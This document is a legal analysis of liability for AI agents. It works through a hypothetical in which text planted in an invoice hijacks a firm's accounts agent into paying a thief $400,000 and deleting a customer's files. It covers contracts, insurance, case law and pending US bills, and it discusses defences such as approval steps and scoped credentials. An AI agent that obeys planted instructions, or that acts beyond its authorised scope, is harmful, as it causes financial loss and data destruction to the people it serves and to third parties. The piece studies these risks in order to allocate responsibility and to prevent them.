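The same clauses apply between M and P in the original case, where P is M's customer. There, D, P and M shared the fault 3 to 2 to 1 and paid C $45,000, $30,000 and $15,000. If P has indemnified M against C's claim, P also pays M's $15,000, for a total of $45,000. If D has given P a similar indemnity, D pays the whole $90,000.

That would reverse much of the division of liability under tort law. Even if a jury found that M's model was defective, or that P should never have let an accounts agent delete files, D would still pay, despite being the least expert of the three firms. C would notice no difference unless D went bankrupt, and could then still collect from P and M.

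Courts limit such clauses. In 1987 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that a firm can be indemnified for its own negligence only if the contract expressly says so. Many other states also require clear wording. A clause that covers claims related to the customer's applications does not mention the vendor's own negligence, so in Texas P and D would have a strong defence against an indemnity claim. Anthropic also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the protected party's wilful misconduct, violation of the law or breach of the agreement, but that list does not clearly include ordinary negligence.

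The vendors' indemnities would not help D, because in all six business agreements they cover intellectual-property claims, such as an allegation that a model copied a novelist's work. OpenAI withdraws even this cover for its model's output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A supplier might therefore truthfully tell a business that it is indemnified for what the AI does, even though the indemnity would not cover a hijacking.

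### Consumers who buy an agent

A consumer usually has less protection from the vendor than D has. ConductAtlas puts OpenAI's consumer cap at effectively $100, so a consumer whose agent sent $3,000 to a thief because of a planted email could recover only about $100 from OpenAI. The bank is a better source of compensation if Regulation E's $50 or $500 limit on consumers' losses applies. OpenAI's terms do not affect the bank's duties, and they require users to report errors promptly to their bank.

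The terms that apply depend more on the user's plan than on the work. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) govern its products for individuals. Anthropic says they also cover Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office tasks, when used through a personal plan. A sole trader who pays invoices with Cowork on a personal plan would be under the consumer terms. According to ConductAtlas (2026), individual users have to cover Anthropic's costs if their breach of the terms leads to a claim against the company.

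The websites an agent visits may have their own terms. An Instacart clause quoted by ConductAtlas makes users of the grocery service responsible for access by "AI Agents you enable or that operate on your behalf". If a thief hijacked a user's shopping agent to defraud Instacart, the user might have to cover Instacart's loss as well as their own.

Consumers have some defences that D lacks. American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning that the stronger party imposed it unfairly and its content is harsh. ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI's cap might face such a challenge. A consumer who clicked "agree" with no chance to bargain can easily show unfair imposition. Harshness is harder to show, because OpenAI would argue that it cannot reasonably insure a bank account in return for a $20 subscription. That argument is less persuasive for a product sold specifically to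 make payments. The EU's ban on excluding liability for defective products also protects individuals, whatever terms they accepted.

### When courts set a cap aside

A business that signs a contract capping the other party's liability is normally bound by the cap, but most American states do not let a firm limit its liability for gross negligence. California courts describe gross negligence as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a reasonable firm would do.

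In the leading New York case, *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at a fire-alarm company allegedly ignored signals from a burning skyscraper after misunderstanding a call from the building's engineer. The company's contract excluded or limited its liability. New York's highest court held that such clauses do not protect a company whose conduct shows reckless indifference to the rights of others, and left it to a jury to decide whether this company's conduct did. In a 2012 case over a bank burglary, the same court let customers pursue claims against alarm companies that had allegedly known for weeks, if not months, that their equipment was faulty and had done nothing.

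These cases suggest that D would need to find evidence of more than ordinary negligence in P's records. Failing to stop a new attack that beat a reasonable filter would be ordinary negligence at most. If P's engineers had reported that invoices were hijacking agents and P had kept selling the product without telling anyone, the facts would closely match the alarm cases. P's position would be much better if it had offered a payment hold, even if D had turned it off.

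P could also argue that *Sommer* referred to clauses that limit damages to a "nominal sum", and that $60,000 is not nominal. This is a serious argument when the cap is a year's fees, but a poor one when it is $1,000 for a beta product.

Unlike OpenAI's cap, Anthropic's has no written exception for gross negligence, and it expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. But it applies only as far as the law permits, and California law governs the contracts of Anthropic's American customers. Under section 1668 of the California Civil Code, a firm cannot contract out of responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also bars firms from limiting damages for wilful injury. The court left firms free to limit damages for a simple breach of contract.

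The main California authority on gross negligence is a 2007 case about a disabled girl who drowned at a city's summer camp. The California Supreme Court held that the release her parent had signed could not protect the city from a claim for gross negligence. A court could treat a liability cap between two businesses differently, so D could not be sure that the holding would apply.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

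The dispute to watch on liability caps is between Delta Air Lines and its cyber-security supplier, CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to an amount in the single-digit millions.

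Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It alleged that CrowdStrike had not tested the update on even one computer before releasing it, and that the update had reached Delta's machines even though Delta had turned off automatic updates. If the contract's cap applied, Delta would recover at most one or two percent of its claimed loss, so it pleaded gross negligence and computer trespass as well as breach of contract.

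CrowdStrike argued that Delta could not turn a contract dispute into a tort claim. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the gross-negligence and trespass claims to proceed, along with part of a fraud claim. She relied on the allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault. She did not decide whether the cap was enforceable.

If P had released a software change without testing it on a single planted invoice, D would compare its case with Delta's. Tests for prompt injection are widely available, and a supplier that skips them looks much like one that skips a trial installation. P would answer that a test on one computer would have revealed CrowdStrike's fault every time, whereas an agent could pass tests against a few known attacks and still be hijacked by a new one. The comparison with Delta is strong if P did no testing and much weaker if it tested reasonably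 and missed something.

Delta also alleged an intrusion that it had not agreed to. D cannot make that claim against P, because D installed P's agent and gave it access to the bank account. The thief had no such permission, but the thief's intrusion was not P's. Even if Delta wins, D would still have to prove gross negligence on its own facts, and an arbitrator might hear its case instead of a judge.

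### People outside the contract

Neither C nor the 3,000 people whose records the thief copied agreed to P's terms or M's, so the liability caps in those terms do not reduce what they can claim from P and M in tort. According to ConductAtlas, a business building on OpenAI's models likewise remains fully liable to its own customers, whatever limits OpenAI has set on its own liability.

D can limit its liability to C in their contract. If C pays D $10,000 a year and D's terms have the usual cap of one year's fees, C could recover only $10,000 of its $90,000 loss from D unless it proved gross negligence. C's lawyers would then have a much stronger reason to pursue D's suppliers, P and M, which have no contract with C that limits their liability.

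A liability cap gives D less protection against claims by the 3,000 people. Many of them may be employees of customers or suppliers and have no contract with D. Those who do have one may still have rights they cannot sign away. For instance, California's consumer privacy statute voids any contract term that purports to waive the rights it grants, including the right to sue after certain data thefts.

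### What insurers will pay

If the contracts leave most of the loss with D, D will turn to its insurers. Verisk, which drafts the standard liability forms most American insurers use, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to policies from January 2026. The broadest of these removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. Another removes only the cover for defamation and similar injuries, and a third applies to policies covering products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It removes cover for claims from any actual or alleged use of AI.

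The phrase "arising out of" usually requires only a loose connection. An insurer could argue that C's loss arose out of generative AI because the agent ran on a language model. D could argue that the loss arose out of a theft, but the agent's role would be hard to deny.

But these exclusions would change little for D, because a general liability policy would probably not have covered its losses anyway. The standard form does not treat electronic data as tangible property and separately excludes most liability for losing it. D needs a cyber policy to cover C's $90,000 and the cost of notifying the 3,000 people, and it should check that policy for an AI exclusion before anything goes wrong.

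The stolen $400,000 belongs under crime insurance, and courts have disagreed about similar frauds. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), thieves sent emails that appeared to come from a company's president, and staff transferred about $4.8 million. A federal appeals court held that the company's computer fraud coverage applied, even though employees had made the transfer themselves. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a different appeals court reached the opposite result for an oil company that changed a supplier's bank details after a phone call and a false email, because it thought the email was only incidental to the fraud.

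D's claim looks better than either of these because the planted text controlled D's software directly, with no employee making a mistaken decision in between. The insurer would argue that the agent was authorised to use D's systems. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected a seafood importer's claim under an exclusion for data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use the company's computers. An agent is not a natural person, so D could argue that an exclusion worded that way does not apply. Insurers will probably change that wording after paying a few such claims.

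Many policies also have a separate, much lower limit for losses caused by someone tricking the insured, often $100,000 or $250,000. If D's insurer classified a hijacking as trickery and the limit was $250,000, D would receive that sum less its deductible. Even with $60,000 from P, D would be at least $90,000 short. Specialist AI cover is also available. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and since 2025 the firm Armilla has offered cover for AI errors backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. A buyer would need to confirm that such a policy treats a hijacking as a failure of the AI and not as an excluded cyber-attack.

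### Anthropic's warning to investors

Suppliers do not think their contracts fully settle who is liable. Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Companies list many risks for investors, partly to protect themselves from later claims that they hid something, so the warning is not an admission that Anthropic expects to pay. A claimant could still quote it against a developer that told a court the law clearly makes the deployer liable for everything.

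Melcher, Culp and Harned, lawyers who advise the industry, warn in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that firms that build agents should not assume that merely supplying the technology protects them, because it is unresolved how liability is divided among agent developers, the websites their agents use and the users. They recommend audit logs, ways to hand decisions to a person, and simulated attacks before release. They expect that the outcome of a dispute may depend partly on what the developer can show it did to comply with the law.

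M's greatest uncertainty is how much it might owe people like C, strangers whose files or data its customers' agents can reach, because those people have not agreed to any limit. M can calculate the most it could owe P from a year's invoices, unless an exception applies. An indemnity from P helps only while P can pay, and one successful attack on all of P's customers could leave P unable to pay anyone.

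## Arguments and bills on who should bear the loss

Under current American law, D would probably bear most of the $400,000 loss, and C would have difficulty recovering its $90,000. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about whether that is right. Some would make the model developer pay, some the deployer, and some whichever firm could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. Others would divide the loss among all the firms. The dispute involves two aims, compensating victims and giving firms a reason to prevent future thefts, and a rule that serves one may not serve the other.

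### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued around 1970 that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the losses the party would otherwise expect to pay. The goal is to minimize the combined cost of losses and precautions, so a precaution that costs more than it saves is a waste.

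Suppose, as before, that an accounts agent like D's has a 1 in 200 chance of being hijacked each year. A hijacking would cost $490,000 in stolen money and erased files, so the expected loss is $2,450 a year. The costs below are invented, except for the clerk's time, which comes from the earlier calculation. The example also assumes that the approval step and the tighter permissions always work.

| Firm | Precaution | Yearly cost per customer | Expected loss prevented per year |
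|---|---|---|---|
| D | A clerk approves large payments, and the agent cannot delete files | $300 | $2,450 |
| P | The same limits as default settings, for $200,000 a year across 1,000 customers | $200, plus D's $300 for the clerk | $2,450 |
| M | Extra training that halves successful hijackings, for $30 million a year across 100,000 business customers | $300 | $1,225 |

D looks like the cheapest avoider, but only if P's software has these settings and D knows it needs them. D sees only one company's invoices and doesn't know that the risk is 1 in 200, while P can see attacks on all its customers and can change the default for everyone in a day. Calabresi later accounted for this by asking who is best placed to compare the costs and then act. That is P if D bought a finished agent and never saw a clear warning, D if D switched off a payment hold whose purpose P had explained, and M if M knew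 of a weakness that P could not have discovered.

The firms' precautions also overlap. Once D and P have taken theirs, M's extra training saves almost none of the $2,450. It would still protect the 3,000 people's records, which the other two precautions don't protect, so M may be the cheapest avoider of that loss but not of the others.

No court has reliable figures of this kind, but a legislature could use the idea without calculating anything in individual cases. For example, it could make platforms liable for their default settings and deployers liable for changes to them. Firms can correct a bad rule by contract, as when P charges D more for an agent without a payment hold. C cannot bargain with anyone about D's agent, so the choice of rule matters most for strangers like C.

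### Making the developer pay

Supporters of developer liability point out that a hijacking works only if the model obeys planted text. They argue that only the developer can train this weakness out of a model it hosts, and that a developer that pays for the resulting losses has a reason to reduce it. They add that developers now use contracts to pass the cost to smaller firms that cannot test or repair the model.

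The best reply is that a developer can control its model without controlling the loss. M could not see that P had let an invoice-reading agent delete files, and a payment hold would have saved the $400,000 no matter how badly M's model behaved. If M had to cover losses like D's and C's for 100,000 similar customers, it would pay about $245 million a year. Unless M charged by use, people who only wanted translations would help pay for other people's stolen money.

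M could address that problem by charging more for payment agents, refusing dangerous uses and claiming contribution from P. A developer that hosts its model can take these steps, but one that publishes its weights may have no customer to charge or refuse, so the argument for making it pay is weaker.

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Congress, *S. 2937*, 2025) would write much of the developer position into federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products, ending M's argument that a hosted model is a service. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. It would also be strictly liable for a system in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition, even if the claimant had never dealt with it. For a design claim, the claimant would normally still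 have to show a reasonable alternative design, so D's or C's lawyers would need the same comparisons between models as they do now.

Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would define a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system for their own use or someone else's, according to the sponsors' summary. Both M and P fit that description. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, reads the bill as also covering AI components inside larger systems.

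D would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's copy of the bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by the deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters, for example, the product's purpose or function. Switching off P's payment hold would not qualify, because P supplied the switch. A court would have to dismiss D from the case if the developer was a party and could pay. If M and P were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, however, D would be liable in their place for defects in their products and could then try to recover the money from them.

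The bill has a serious gap for business victims. The heading of its section on developer liability refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but section 301 gives the right to sue to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. On the ordinary meaning of "individual", D could not sue, and neither could C if it is a company. C could sue if it is a private person, and so could the 3,000 people if a court accepted that losing control of their records was a harm.

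D might gain more from section 201, which makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, including state-law liability, for harm an AI system causes. D could use it to challenge P's $60,000 cap. P would reply that a cap of one year's fees is standard in the industry, and a judge would have to decide whether a standard term can be unreasonable.

The bill has no special rule for attackers. It covers systems that are dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and developers test for planted text, which shows that they foresee it. A court may also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, unless something else was the sole cause. That inference is easier to draw when an agent goes wrong without an attacker. In a hijacking, M would blame the thief, but the thief is not the sole cause if a weakness in the model made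 the hijacking possible.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. Her draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). C is plainly a third party, but D is a customer of P and might have to rely on its contract. This strict liability would not by itself stop a developer from arguing that a criminal caused the loss, so the final text would need to address that argument if Congress wanted it to cover hijackings.

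Strict liability also has an advantage over negligence rules, because a developer that must pay even when it was careful has to consider whether to sell a model for unattended payments at all, as well as how carefully to train it.

### Two model bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is the only one of these texts that refers to prompt injection by name. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the bill for state legislatures to adopt. The bill treats the developer of a frontier model as a product manufacturer. To decide whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether the developer and other firms had safeguards "reasonably robust" against prompt injection. Matching industry practice would not be a complete defense.

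M could avoid manufacturer status by proving that somebody else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Sending the model instructions, giving it documents to search, doing routine further training and using it within the developer's documentation do not count as alterations. P did nothing more than that, so M would remain the manufacturer. M also could not argue that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. California's AB 316 has a similar rule.

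The bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. C could therefore try to collect its whole $90,000 from M, and M could claim contribution from P and D. The bill would also void any promise to indemnify a frontier developer. On the earlier figures, M would then have to bear its own $15,000 instead of passing it to P. But the ban would not cover a promise to indemnify P unless P is also a frontier developer, so D, the smallest of the three, could still end up paying its own $45,000 and P's $30,000.

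The evidence rules would help C more. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

The bill has two weaknesses as a remedy for D's case. It works through each state's existing product liability law and does not abolish the economic-loss rule, so it would probably not cover D's stolen $400,000. It also covers only models capable of causing deaths, severe harm or major disruption of infrastructure without human control. A small model that reads invoices and follows thieves' instructions might fall outside that definition.

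The institute's other model bill, from July 2026, is stricter and much narrower. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The bill would cover only harm that includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, counted per event or over any 12 months. Only frontier developers would pay, and deployers would be exempt. The institute compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

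D's case is far below the $1 billion threshold. If a thief used one planted message to erase files at many companies, and courts counted those files as property, about 11,000 losses the size of C's would reach it. Such an attack is possible because many businesses use the same model. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would still exclude a capable model trained with fewer operations.

### Making the deployer pay

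The case for holding the deployer liable is that it chose what its agent could reach, saved the wages of the people who used to do the work, and was the only firm the customer had dealt with. If deployers paid for hijackings, they would give agents less access and demand safer software. Customers who benefited from the lower costs would also share in paying for the risk.

One objection to making deployers pay is that a ten-person firm cannot inspect a model or tell a careful platform from a careless one. If deployers always paid, model developers and platforms would also lose much of their reason to improve. Supporters can reply that deployers would buy from platforms that guaranteed their work, which would reward the safer ones. That is sound in principle, but all six of the business agreements compared earlier cap liability at about a year's fees, so a small customer can hardly shop around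 for a guarantee.

A better version of the position would make the deployer liable only for decisions it understood. The platform would be liable for an unsafe default, and the deployer for removing a safeguard after a clear warning. Under the AI LEAD Act, an innocent deployer would pay in the developer's place only if the developer were insolvent or otherwise out of the victim's reach. A Senate discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

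### Sharing the loss

In most hijackings several firms could have done better. Making each of them pay keeps some pressure on all of them and gives the victim more than one source of money. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decision systems already takes this approach in discrimination cases, dividing fault between developers and deployers by their relative responsibility. The law might apply if planted text made a recruitment agent reject every applicant over 50, but it would not apply to D's payments or C's files.

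Economists object that sharing the loss can weaken each firm's reason to take care. Suppose a precaution would cost P $300 a year for each customer and prevent $450 a year of expected losses to people like C. The precaution is worth taking, but if P expects to pay only a third of any loss, it saves only $150 and will not spend the $300.

P's share depends on how the others behaved. If D and M were careful and P was not, P is the only firm at fault and expects to pay the full $450. Dividing the loss by fault therefore gives each firm a reason to take its precaution, as long as it expects the others to take theirs. But if the jury assigns the thief 40 percent of the fault and P cannot be made to pay his share, P expects to pay only $270, which is less than the precaution costs. This is a good reason for a legislature to leave the thief out when dividing the loss, or to make the careless firms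 cover his share.

Insurance is another way to spread the loss. At an expected loss of $2,450, an insurer that added a third for its costs and profit would charge D about $3,270 a year, and D and C could receive their money without proving whose part had failed. An insured firm has less reason to be careful, but an insurer can charge less to customers who keep an approval step. A law could also require platforms to carry the cover. One insurer could then inspect P's software for all 1,000 customers, which would be far cheaper than inspecting each customer. The main difficulty, which P would also face with a higher cap, is that an attack could hit every customer at once. If the insurer limited its payout for each attack, some victims would not be fully compensated after the worst ones.

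### The case for existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, makes a similar argument. Supporters of this approach argue that tort law is flexible, since judges have already adapted it to cars, drugs and computers, and fear that new rules would slow American firms. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China at a September 2026 hearing.

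Bessent's sentence describes a rule that American courts do not apply. M could have built the model that sent D's money to a thief and still owe D nothing, because the component-supplier rule and the economic-loss rule both protect M. A government would need something closer to Trahan's draft to make creators liable for whatever they build.

The competition argument is also weaker for liability than for licensing, because American courts can hear claims over foreign products sold in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would also require foreign developers to appoint someone in the country to receive lawsuits. Enforcing a judgment against a foreign company that only publishes weights could still be difficult, which would leave American developers at some disadvantage.

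Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might leave nobody liable, Stanciuc reports. Crimes such as fraud usually require a guilty state of mind, which the law does not attribute to software. If no person intended the act, and the developer and deployer were reasonably careful, the victim may have nobody to sue.

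One reply is that the law often leaves victims to bear their own losses when everyone was careful. But a firm that replaces employees with agents may escape the liability employers have for their employees' wrongs, so victims lose a source of compensation. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to prevent an agent's wrongdoing would let some of these victims recover, but they would still have to prove carelessness.

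Weil's point needs some adjustment for a hijacking, because the thief had a guilty mind and is liable. The difficulty is collecting the money. D is in much the same position in practice, because the economic-loss rule may protect M and limit D to its contract with P even if both firms were careless. Weil's argument supports a new rule for agents that act alone, while D's case supports changing the rules on financial loss.

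### The hacking bill

Intent is a problem under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, because prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department cybercrime official, as saying that he would not pursue a charge under the present law for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, partly disagrees, arguing that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do.

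The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend that law. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also bring cases.

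This bill would not help D much. D's agent used access that D had given it, so a court might find that it had not hacked anything. C has a slightly better argument, because destroying data already counts as damage under the hacking law, but C would still have to show that the access was unauthorised. The bill would matter more if planted text had made D's agent break into a supplier's server. M could then be liable for weak safeguards even though the thief gave the order, but D would not be liable if it had no idea of the danger.

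Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the September hearing, proposed two further changes, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Consumers could sue developers and deployers under the hacking law, and strict liability would apply when a cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. Neither change would help D, a business whose loss was financial.

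The table gives the position in early December 2026. Federal bills will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again.

| Text | Status | Agent hijacked by an attacker | Agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Developer liable if the weakness is a defect or the warning was inadequate | Same test, but a defect is easier to infer |
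| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Developer liable if the agent hacked a computer and safeguards were unreasonable | Same rule, and the bill's main target |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Developer liable despite care, but the thief's role could be disputed | Developer liable despite care |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Enacted, effective January 2027 | Only if the result is discrimination | Only if the result is discrimination |
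| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill for states | Courts weigh safeguards against prompt injection | Autonomy is no defence |
| Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Model bill, July 2026 | Developer pays above the threshold | Developer pays above the threshold |

News reports disagree about whether the Hawley-Murphy bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, but LaCasse reports only plans to introduce it, and Hawley's release used the word "announced".

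*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could displace AB 316 and Colorado's statute but leave ordinary negligence claims intact.

### Approval steps and proof of authority

Some proposals spell out what a careful firm should do, which would make any of these liability rules easier to apply. The simplest is to make human approval the standard of care for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a new account, deleting a customer's files or sending out personal records. A firm that let an agent do these things alone would be considered careless unless it had a good reason. C could prove its case from the settings and the log, without an expert on language models.

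The objection is that busy clerks stop reading what they approve, so the firm's approval records would look careful but protect nobody. The approval screen should also take the payee, account number and amount directly from the payment order, because a hijacked agent that writes the description can make a transfer to a thief look like a routine bill.

These problems justify limiting the standard to a few dangerous actions and requiring a check that works in practice. Similarly, under the institute's product liability bill, a control that is impractical under realistic conditions would not by itself keep a model from being defective. But the bill applies this test to the model, while the approval step is usually in the platform's software. A law aimed at hijacking should require P to build the step and D to use it.

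Another proposal is certified delegation, in which the deployer gives its agent a signed digital credential stating whom it acts for and what it may do. A bank or website checks the credential before accepting an order. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, covers verifiable delegation among other subjects.

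A credential proves where the agent's authority came from, but a hijacked agent still has its genuine credential. If D's credential said only that the agent could pay invoices, the bank would have accepted the $400,000 transfer, and the signed record might have helped the bank show that D had authorised it. If the credential limited payments to approved accounts, or to $25,000 without a second signature, the bank could have refused the order even though the thief had fooled the model.

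The benefit therefore depends on the limits that D sets and on whether the bank must enforce them. A good rule would put the loss on D if it issued an unlimited credential after a clear warning, and on the bank if it ignored a limit. P would be liable for software that made unlimited authority the default. This rule would settle who is responsible for many stolen payments. It would do less for C, whose files were already inside D's systems, unless the storage software checked the same credential before deleting anything.
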